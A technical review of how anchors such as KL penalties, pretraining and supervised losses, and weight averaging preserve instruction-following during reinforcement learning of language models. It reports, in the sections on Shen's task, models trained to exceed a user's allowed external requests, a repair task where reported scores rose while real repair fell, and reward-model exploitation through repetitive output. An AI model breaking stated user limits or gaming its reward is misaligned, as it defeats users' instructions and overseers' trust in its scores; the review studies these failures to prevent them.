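# Supervised, Preference and Safety Data as Anchors in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

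## How reinforcement learning can weaken instruction-following, and where an anchor can act

Pretraining fits a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns that network into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often depends only on the end result, such as whether a maths answer is right or whether repaired software passes its tests, and not on how the model reached it. This kind of reward, called an *outcome reward*, can greatly improve the model's ability. But training on it can also weaken habits learned in earlier stages, such as keeping to a word limit or leaving alone files the user told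 it not to touch.

An *anchor* is anything a developer adds to reinforcement learning to preserve behaviour that the task reward does not reward. Researchers need two measurements to judge an anchor. *Constraint compliance* is how often the model keeps to stated limits on how it may do a task, whether or not it finishes the task. *Capability loss* is how much worse the model performs on the task than it would after the same training without the anchor.

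### The training methods in outline

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy*: the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The second kind uses preference data. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score. Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's scores. The third kind uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is necessary.

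Reinforcement learning on either sort of reward usually takes the form of a policy-gradient method. The trainer samples responses from the current policy (which makes them *on-policy* data, unlike text by people or other models), works out an *advantage* for each, meaning how much better it scored than expected, and moves its probability up or down accordingly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises

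$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the probability of a word or word-piece under the new policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio far from 1 in a single update. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. It samples $G$ attempts at the same prompt and compares them with each other:

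$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update.

Most recipes also include a *KL penalty*, a charge on the policy for giving its responses probabilities different from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model from which training started. The objective becomes

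$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and its ideal solution has a simple form: $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and the weight $\beta$ sets how steeply.

### One task where breaking the rule pays

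Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which a model must complete computing jobs, partly on local machines and partly through requests to an external service. The instructions state how many external requests the user allows. The software does not enforce this limit, so requests beyond it still produce real work, which is what the reward measures.

In one pair of runs on the same jobs, a model that made 9 external requests completed work worth 0.708, and one that made 17 completed work worth 1.000. Suppose the user has allowed only 9 requests, reward equals work, and GRPO samples four attempts, two with 9 requests and two with 17. The mean reward is 0.854 and the standard deviation is 0.146, so the two compliant attempts get an advantage of −1 and the two violating attempts get +1. The update makes the model less likely to obey the limit, even though the reward is measured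 correctly and the extra work is genuine.

An outcome reward neither selects for nor removes violations that leave the result unchanged. Suppose an attempt makes nine requests but sends two of them through an account the user has excluded. It gets the same reward, and so the same advantage, as a clean attempt with the same output. If the other attempts in the group failed, the update makes both successful attempts, and therefore the violation, more likely.

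Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on the task reward alone, then tested it 48 times with a restricted allowance of requests. The share of attempts that broke the rule rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Task performance also rose, from 0.675 to 0.908 under the restriction and from 0.834 to 0.999 on versions of the tasks where the user had allowed more requests. A developer who looked only at performance would have seen only improvement. In a second family of tasks, on software repair, the reported score approached its maximum while actual repair declined, a more familiar failure in which the reward measures the wrong thing.

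Shen chose the tasks so that some violation always earns more than the best compliant strategy. The results show that instruction-following can erode under clearly stated rules, but they don't measure how common such conflicts are in ordinary training data. They do suggest that the conflicts need not be common for erosion to occur. When only a quarter of the training tasks had a restricted allowance, profitable violations reached 18.8%, compared with 81.3% at the same point when all the tasks were restricted. With continued training, the mixed set reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

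### Does ordinary reasoning training erode instruction-following?

Ignoring a word limit does not usually make a maths answer more correct, so maths training gives a model little incentive to do it. Several researchers nevertheless report that such training weakens instruction-following. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the side effects that it calls a tax on this kind of training. It cites earlier studies for this effect, and the figures it presents alongside concern a different side effect, the tendency to attempt questions that the model would once have declined.

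*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the main study they cite, introduces MathIF, a test of 420 maths problems. Each problem has one to three added constraints that a program can check: a maximum length, a required language, no commas, or a fixed closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models achieved strict compliance, meaning it satisfied every constraint, on 50.71% of prompts. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so the more useful evidence comes from the study's training runs, which applied GRPO to four base models on about 40,000 maths problems.

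| Base model | Strict compliance before (%) | After outcome-reward training (%) | With a small bonus for format (%) | Maths accuracy, before → after outcome-reward training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

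Compliance fell in all four runs, by about 2, 23, 4 and 8 prompts out of 420. A rate near 10% on a test of that size has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so only the drop on Qwen2.5-7B stands out from sampling error. These are also base models, without instruction training, and their compliance was already low before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's compliance more than reinforcement learning did, to 7.86%.

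Length may account for part of the effect. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under different caps on response length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens (words or word-pieces), strict compliance rose from 17.14% to 19.05% while maths accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a cap of 8,000, compliance fell to 14.29% and accuracy rose to 39.82%. They also tested Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, and found that repeating the constraint at the end of its reasoning raised compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, while correctness fell by about six points. Apparently that model could often follow the constraint, but the constraint had lost its influence by the time the model wrote its answer. If so, some of the apparent loss of instruction-following is a side effect of longer answers.

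*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports partly contrary results. It trained two base models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on IFEval, a standard set of 541 prompts with checkable constraints. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average compliance rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts complied fell by 9.8 points. On prompts where it had sometimes succeeded, the model moved towards always succeeding or always failing, and the second model showed the same pattern. On MathIF, strict compliance barely changed (25.0% to 25.3%), while correctness rose from 35.9% to 47.2%. Each training configuration was run only once, so the size of these shifts is uncertain.

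The falling best-of-32 figure is especially relevant to anchors because reinforcement learning can only reward compliance that the policy still sometimes produces. If every attempt at a prompt fails, the group-relative advantages are all zero, and a later stage of reinforcement learning gets no signal from that prompt.

### The case that safety survives

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report more reassuring results for a related behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code, and two automated judges graded the responses for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006). For two models given supervised fine-tuning on worked maths solutions, the score rose by 0.828.

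This is good evidence against a large average effect, though the individual models tell a less even story. In the authors' own runs on models with instruction training, capability hardly changed: the 7B model went from 91.4% to 90.4% on grade-school maths, the 32B model from 95.5% to 95.6%. A run that leaves the policy nearly where it was is a weak test of whether training erodes anything. Other reinforcement-learning models in the comparison did learn a lot, one of them going from 65.6% to 90.2% on the same test, but that one started from a base model which already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set. The 32B run also has an exception, since its harmful-answer rate on that set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. And the supervised models had gained far more on hard competition problems than the reinforcement-learning models, so the comparison does not hold the amount of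 learning equal. (Other studies that do match it also tend to find that on-policy training forgets less.)

The most helpful thing in the paper may be its theory, because it also accounts for Shen's opposite result. Cho and colleagues treat a response as following one of several paths, each with a fixed success rate $g$ and a fixed safety rate $s$. At the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, the change in safety on a given prompt is

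$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}.$$

Safety drifts only if it varies together with reward. Whether a model solves an equation has little to do with whether it would write hate speech, so the covariance should be near zero. In the API task the violating paths are the ones that earn more; the covariance is negative by design, and compliance falls. (For a graded reward, $g$ stands for the expected reward.)

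The studies also differ in what they test. Harmful chat prompts are unlike maths training and test a separate behaviour, refusal. MathIF adds constraints to the kind of problem the model trained on, where longer reasoning can lead the model to neglect them. Shen's limits apply to the rewarded actions themselves. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning weakens adherence to a rule more when the rule is closer to the rewarded behaviour. This is an inference across experiments, because no single study varies that closeness while holding the model and the training fixed.

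The theory also leaves out interference inside the network. It solves for each prompt separately, and a maths reward does not score prompts outside the training set, so any change in how the model handles a harmful request must come from that interference.

### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

The KL penalty is already a kind of anchor, but its weakness follows from the ideal solution given earlier. If one response earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the API example, the gap is 0.292. With $\beta = 0.12$, the odds of violating grow about elevenfold, so a violation rate of 10% ends near 56%. With $\beta = 0.04$, it ends above 99%. A much larger $\beta$ would hold the rate down, but it would equally limit any legitimate improvement worth 0.292, because the penalty depends only on how the probabilities change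 and not on whether the change is wanted.

Wei and colleagues found this trade-off when they took a model that had finished maths training and trained it further on following constraints. Without a KL penalty, the second stage improved constraint-following but sharply reduced maths performance. A penalty weight of 0.12 largely preserved maths performance but gave the smallest gain in constraint-following of the four settings they tried, and no weight gave good results on both. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the same problem, reporting that a penalty for moving away from a fixed model hinders progress wherever the policy needs to change, yet removing the penalty often leads to incoherent output.

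One response is to vary the constraint across examples. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which deals with supervised fine-tuning, sets a separate limit on divergence for each example, tight on high-risk ones and loose elsewhere. This requires a way to tell which examples are risky. Another limitation of the standard penalty is that trainers compute it only on training prompts, so the policy can drift on other prompts without penalty.

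### Three places to add something

A developer can add more protection in three ways. The first is to train on fixed text, such as pretraining documents or example responses, with a separate loss alongside the reinforcement learning update. The second is to add prompts with their own reward, such as harmful requests whose answers a safety model grades. The third is to change the reward on the task itself, for example by deducting points when an attempt breaks a rule.

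An artificial case shows why it matters where an anchor acts. Suppose the policy is a lookup table with one row for each prompt, which gives the probability of every possible response, and training on a prompt changes only that prompt's row. The policy is trained on the API task, with an added imitation loss on ten thousand exemplary dialogues and a safety reward on ten thousand harmful requests. Even if those twenty thousand rows turn out perfectly, the row for the API task ends up exactly where it would have without them, with most of its probability on 17 requests. Deducting more than 0.292 from the reward when the policy exceeds the allowance does change the advantages in that row, and gives nine requests a higher reward than 17. Shen et al. (2026) tried such penalties on real models.

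Real models do share parameters between prompts, and the first two kinds of anchor depend on it. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ that makes response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ more likely changes the log-probability of response $y$ to a task prompt $x$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

This product is zero in the lookup table whenever the prompts differ, but in a neural network it can be positive or negative, and neither method determines its sign. A safety example may make the model more careful on the API task, have no effect on it, or make the model worse at it.

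Experiments by Wei and colleagues show that training on one kind of prompt can harm performance on another. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on following constraints, its maths responses shifted from step-by-step working to immediate answers, and the share of maths prompts on which every sampled attempt failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. They did not mix the two kinds of prompt in one run, and doing so might have prevented much of this decline. Still, a developer who adds constraint-following prompts to protect compliance is relying on the same kind of transfer that damaged maths performance here.

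The lookup table overstates the contrast in one respect. If the fixed text includes compliant solutions to the API task, or the extra prompts are copies of that task with a compliance reward, training on them changes the task's own row. The important distinction is whether an anchor acts on the task prompts or elsewhere.

Direct action works only if something can detect the violation. Shen's environments log every request, so a program can check the requests against the allowance. When no check can recognise a breach, no penalty can be applied, and a developer has to rely on examples or on prompts from other settings, and on whatever transfers through the shared parameters.

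## Adding a pretraining loss to the reinforcement learning update

Developers can help a model keep its earlier abilities during reinforcement learning by also training it, in the same updates, on the kind of text that taught it those abilities. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, a family of models it made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the method PPO-ptx. OpenAI introduced it because reinforcement learning had made GPT-3 more useful to customers but worse at several standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. Researchers call this kind of decline in performance an *alignment tax*.

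InstructGPT's reward was a preference score, based on contractors' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, rather than an outcome reward. But the alignment tax arose in much the same way as the losses under outcome rewards. The update favoured whatever scored well on customers' prompts, which rarely tested French.

### The combined objective

PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi}}\!\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\!\left[\log\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(x)\right].$$

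The first expectation is over customer prompts $x$ and responses $y$ sampled from the current policy $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi$. The reward model gives each response the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The $\beta$ term is the KL penalty for diverging from $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the supervised model from which reinforcement learning began. In the second expectation, $x$ is a passage of pretraining text, and $\log\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(x)$ is the log-probability the policy assigns to the whole passage, summed over its tokens. The coefficient $\gamma$ weights this second expectation, and setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

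The pretraining term is itself a KL penalty in disguise. For text drawn from a distribution $D$ with entropy $H(D)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\log\pi(x)]=-H(D)-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so raising this term reduces the policy's divergence from the pretraining text. Because that text covers a wide range of material, this also limits some of the drift that the standard penalty misses.

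But the two penalties pull the policy towards different targets. The $\beta$ term keeps it near a supervised model that already follows instructions, while the $\gamma$ term pulls it towards internet text, and so towards GPT-3 before it learned to follow instructions.

### One update, with the numbers

In each iteration, Ouyang and colleagues collected 512 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. They split these at random into eight minibatches of 64 and used each once. For each minibatch, they computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by $\gamma=27.8$, and added both to the same buffer before updating the model's weights.

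They used eight times as many pretraining examples as episodes. If the trainer spreads the examples evenly, each minibatch has 64 episodes and 512 pretraining examples, and each iteration has 512 episodes and 4,096 examples. A full run of 256,000 episodes takes 500 iterations and uses about two million pretraining examples.

The coefficient controls how strongly the pretraining gradient affects the update, while the number of passages affects how accurately the trainer estimates that gradient's direction. If both gradients are averages over their examples, as the expectations in the objective imply, each passage has a weight of 27.8/512, or about 0.054, and each episode has a weight of 1/64, or about 0.016. A passage therefore counts about 3.5 times as much as an episode, before accounting for any difference in gradient size.

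Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining passages per episode while holding the coefficient fixed. With four, loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training, so four were too few to anchor the model. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. They settled on eight, which doubled the training time compared with using none. Even so, the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation to train, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

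The plain PPO models in the comparison also had a KL penalty with $\beta=0.02$ and started from a supervised model whose training had included 10% pretraining text. The results below therefore measure what the pretraining loss adds to these safeguards.

### What it repaired

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on the four tests where the tax was most visible. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting and arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved cases.

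| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, no examples (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
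| French to English, with examples (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, adding the pretraining loss reversed all of the decline PPO had caused on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the declines on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, it raised the model's score above GPT-3's. HellaSwag scores each candidate continuation by the probability the model gives it, which is very close to what the pretraining loss trains.

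Without examples in the prompt, performance recovered less consistently. The largest model regained only about 15% of what it had lost on DROP. A model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8 on that benchmark, so much of the loss probably came from the supervised stage rather than PPO. The smaller models' SQuADv2 scores barely changed (from 45.4 to 45.5 at 1.3 billion parameters, and from 47.4 to 47.2 at 6 billion), and the 6-billion model's DROP score fell from 12.3 to 10.6. Ouyang and colleagues also used SQuADv2 and DROP to test values of the coefficient, so HellaSwag and translation provide more independent evidence.

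Adding the pretraining text did not greatly change how often human raters preferred the model's responses. They preferred the largest PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (± 3 points). On prompts that customers had originally sent to GPT-3, the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO at the larger sizes. Judged by human preference, the loss of capability was therefore small.

The protection also weakened over time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as many episodes, using three random seeds, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and later fell slightly below them. A fixed coefficient seems to have slowed the decline but not stopped it.

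### Would a larger KL penalty have done the same job?

A larger KL penalty would be simpler, since it needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by varying one coefficient at a time. With the pretraining loss coefficient $\gamma$ at 20 or more, the model recovered the performance it had lost on DROP and SQuADv2. The reward model's score on held-out prompts fell as $\gamma$ increased, but only slightly at a value that restored performance on both tests. They found that a $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

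They then set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$, with GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at $\beta=2.0$, a hundred times the default, performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the validation reward dropped considerably. Replacing GPT-3 with the supervised starting model as the reference made little difference.

A plausible explanation is that the two terms act on different text. A KL penalty a hundred times stronger constrains how the model answers customers' prompts, where the reward has to improve, and affects reading comprehension only indirectly. The pretraining loss acts on a broad range of other text, which leaves the model freer to change its answers to those prompts.

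The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining loss in place. Human ratings were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=2$. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with plain PPO, it learned to exploit the reward model with long, repetitive responses, so the score kept rising while human judges saw no matching improvement. Of the methods they compared for restraining the policy, only a penalty on KL divergence or on entropy kept training stable for long. They also adopted the PPO-ptx objective, but to limit the loss of language skills and knowledge. Training on pretraining text does not directly discourage the model from exploiting the reward model on customers' prompts.

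Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes using a pretraining gradient alongside PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The developers found that the KL penalty was enough to offset the drop in performance on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though not on strictly mathematical or coding tests. They limit this claim to their particular reward model. The reading comprehension result conflicts with OpenAI's, but the two teams used different base models, reward models and training data, any of which could change how much a model forgets.

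The Qwen developers found that the method needed far more pretraining data than PPO data, which is consistent with OpenAI's ratio of eight to one. They also found that too small a coefficient on the pretraining loss had little effect on the alignment tax, while too large a coefficient considerably impeded learning from the reward model. The favourable trade-off at a coefficient of 27.8 may therefore not carry over to another model.

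### Replay compared with averaging the weights

Training on a sample of old data to prevent forgetting is a standard technique in machine learning, usually called replay. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared it with a cheaper alternative that involves no extra training. In model averaging, a developer takes the weights from before reinforcement learning, $\theta_0$, and the weights from after it, $\theta$, and mixes them:

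$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

Moving $\alpha$ towards 0 recovers more of the old model, and moving it towards 1 keeps more of the new one. The developer can choose $\alpha$ after training by testing several values, whereas changing the replay coefficient requires a new run.

They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, partly because its pretraining data are public. For replay, they added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. They then plotted each model's reward against its scores on skills learned before alignment. Replay gave a better trade-off than model averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common-sense questions and translation.

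Replay probably did worse than averaging because its sample covered too little of the pretraining data. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so even the largest replay sample had about 1.6 billion, or roughly 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining (Lin and colleagues give 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another). A random sample that small may contain very little text relevant to a particular skill, such as French translation. Averaging doesn't depend on a sample, since the old weights already hold whatever the model had learned.

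Lin and colleagues ran the replay comparison on rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes 32 responses to each prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. Both parts of the training were therefore imitation losses, with no policy gradient, so this was not quite a test of PPO-ptx. In separate PPO runs, they compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. How averaging would compare with PPO-ptx on the same PPO run remains an open question.

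Averaging and replay also move the policy towards different models. In this study, $\theta_0$ had already been trained to follow instructions, so averaging moves the policy back towards a model that follows them, while replaying raw pretraining text moves it towards one that may not. This difference could matter more for constraint compliance than the differences on translation or common sense, but Lin and colleagues did not measure compliance.

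### Pretraining text in more recent work

These experiments all date from 2022 and 2023 and used preference rewards. They are better evidence about how models of that period forgot general skills than about today's long runs of outcome-reward training on mathematics, code and tool use. A developer may still use the original loss without publishing that it does.

Some newer work uses pretraining text as a source of reward during reinforcement learning, to improve the model. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about a passage before predicting its next token, and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts a whole segment of a document, either from the text before it or from the text on both sides, and the reward depends on how the prediction compares with the original.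 Neither method adds a separate loss to preserve old behaviour while the model trains on another reward, so their results provide little evidence about PPO-ptx as an anchor. Moonshot AI did add a loss called PTX when training Kimi K2 (2025), but computed it on curated examples rather than raw pretraining text.

### Do recovered benchmarks mean preserved constraints?

A pretraining loss like the one in InstructGPT may not protect everything a model could do before reinforcement learning. For example, pretraining text contains few examples of anyone keeping to a user's limits. A web page may contain an instruction such as "answer in two paragraphs or less", but the text that follows is often another instruction, a comment or an advertisement, and the loss trains the model to predict that text.

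When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a recipe and asked for a shopping list, it instead wrote the next step of the recipe, which was to bake, uncovered, for 20 to 25 minutes. The PPO-ptx model began with the same line and then listed ingredients. One response isn't enough to tell where that line came from, but GPT-3's answer is a reasonable example of what the pretraining loss rewards. The base models in Fu and colleagues' training runs also complied poorly before any reinforcement learning, so returning fully to a model like that would not restore much compliance.

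Protecting reading comprehension could still help indirectly, because a model has to understand a constraint before it can respect it. A model that has become worse at reading passages may also miss a limit buried in a long set of instructions. Protecting comprehension would preserve the model's ability to comply, but not necessarily its tendency to do so.

InstructGPT's raters recorded whether each response satisfied the constraints in its instruction, so their ratings might have shown whether PPO or PPO-ptx followed constraints better. Ouyang and colleagues present these ratings in charts but give no figures comparing the two methods, and their discussion compares the trained models only with GPT-3, which followed explicit constraints less often. They do mention that the largest PPO-ptx model struggled with instructions containing several constraints, such as a request for ten films made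 in the 1930s and set in France, but they don't say whether plain PPO did better.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, allow a less direct comparison. In one condition, the prompt contained six example questions with answers. In another, it also began with an instruction to answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Declining to comment counts as truthful, so a model that follows the instruction should score higher with it. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers without and with the instruction.

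| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 → 33.5 | 54.6 → 80.7 | 29.7 → 32.2 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 → 34.8 | 58.6 → 76.0 | 47.6 → 49.4 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 → 43.8 | 75.5 → 94.4 | 71.2 → 61.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues note that the smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3. The effect of the instruction is more striking, since it raised plain PPO's score by 17 to 26 points at every size, but the PPO-ptx models, whose benchmark scores had recovered, gained only about two points at the smaller sizes and lost ten at the largest.

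Part of this may be due to the format. A model also trained to predict web text may continue the pattern of the six examples and neglect the instruction above them. When the prompt contained the instruction but no examples, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 81.5%, not far behind plain PPO's 87.9%. The smaller PPO-ptx models still trailed by about 28 and 20 points, so the format can't explain the whole difference. With 817 questions, the sampling error for each score is under two points, but only one model of each kind and size was trained, and automated judges marked the answers.

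A second measure shows no such weakness. Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete sentences likely to elicit offensive text, with and without an instruction to be polite and respectful. On an automated scale from 0 to 1, the instruction lowered average toxicity by 0.015, 0.038 and 0.023 for the three PPO models, from smallest to largest, and by 0.049, 0.023 and 0.038 for the three PPO-ptx models. The pretraining loss therefore seems not to damage every kind of instruction-following. But the TruthfulQA results are enough to reject the general inference, because the models that recovered on reading and translation also responded much less to an explicit instruction.

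Even a clear comparison of the constraint ratings would not show how a pretraining loss affects compliance under outcome rewards. InstructGPT's raters judged whether responses followed the instruction, so its reward model probably favoured compliance already. In Shen's API task, the reward favours breaking the limit, and adding a pretraining loss does not change the advantages. The loss can help only if learning to predict web text happens to make the model more likely to stay within the limit.

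## Adding a supervised loss on chosen examples to each update

Web text rarely shows anyone keeping to a user's limits, so a developer who wants to preserve that behaviour may do better to train on examples of it. An *auxiliary supervised loss* uses selected prompts and responses instead of the random passages in PPO-ptx. One example might pair a coding task that forbids changes to one folder with a solution that leaves the folder alone. The model learns to imitate these responses in the same updates as the reinforcement learning.

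The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for software work, reports that reinforcement learning tended to make a model forget constraints in the system message (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) unless it was trained explicitly to follow them. Without that training, over half of the agentic tasks earned no reward because the model had broken a constraint before its code was evaluated. The developers therefore generated extra requirements for each coding task, added them to the system message, and collected solutions that both solved the task and met the requirements. They used these examples in a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, but the same examples could supply a supervised loss added to each reinforcement learning update.

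### The weight, the sampling ratio and stale examples

The joint loss is usually a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta),$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over all tokens in the chosen responses, and $\mu$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting $\mu=0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and $\mu=1$ gives supervised fine-tuning.

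As with PPO-ptx, a higher sampling ratio (more examples per reinforcement learning attempt) makes the imitation gradient less noisy but not stronger. With a small curated set, the ratio also determines how often each example is repeated. If a developer has 500 examples and uses 50 per update, the model is trained on each one 80 times in 800 updates, and may memorise the responses instead of learning the behaviour they share. Averaging the loss over tokens also gives long examples more influence. A 6,000-token solution counts as much as ten 600-token refusals, so a few long solutions can outweigh many short refusals.

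The weight may need to be larger than one would expect. Suppose the examples include a compliant solution to the very task on which breaking the rule pays, and the policy either complies, with probability $p$, or violates. With GRPO and large groups, the reward lowers the log-odds of complying at a rate proportional to $(1-\mu)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while the imitation loss raises them at a rate proportional to $\mu(1-p)$. The two balance when

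$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\right)^2.$$

With an imitation loss weight of $\mu=0.1$, compliance settles at about 1.2%. Holding it at 90% takes a weight of 0.75. The size of the reward gap doesn't affect these results, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. Smaller groups raise compliance slightly, because when every attempt in a group breaks the rule, the advantages are zero and only the imitation loss contributes to the update. With groups of eight, a weight of 0.1 holds compliance at about 4%. The calculation suggests that a few good examples with a small weight will not offset a reward that consistently favours violations. It doesn't predict what a real model would do, because it treats a whole response as one choice and ignores what the model learns from other prompts.

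Examples also become stale, because the policy changes after someone writes or samples them. An anchor partly depends on this staleness. If the model used to respect a limit and no longer does, training on an old response that respects it pulls the model back. But the loss also trains the model to imitate the rest of the old response, such as its shorter reasoning or clumsier solution. The best examples are therefore those whose old response is still the one the developer wants at the end of training.

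### Kimi K2's loss on hand-selected data

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters and a joint reinforcement learning stage covering mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and open-ended writing. Moonshot AI added the PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to stop the model forgetting valuable data during this stage and to reduce overfitting to the stage's limited set of tasks.

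The PTX loss probably matters more in Kimi K2 than it would alongside a standard KL penalty. Kimi K2's reinforcement learning objective discourages large changes from the previous policy, but that policy changes as training proceeds, so the objective limits the size of each step and not the total drift. The PTX loss ties the model to a fixed set of examples.

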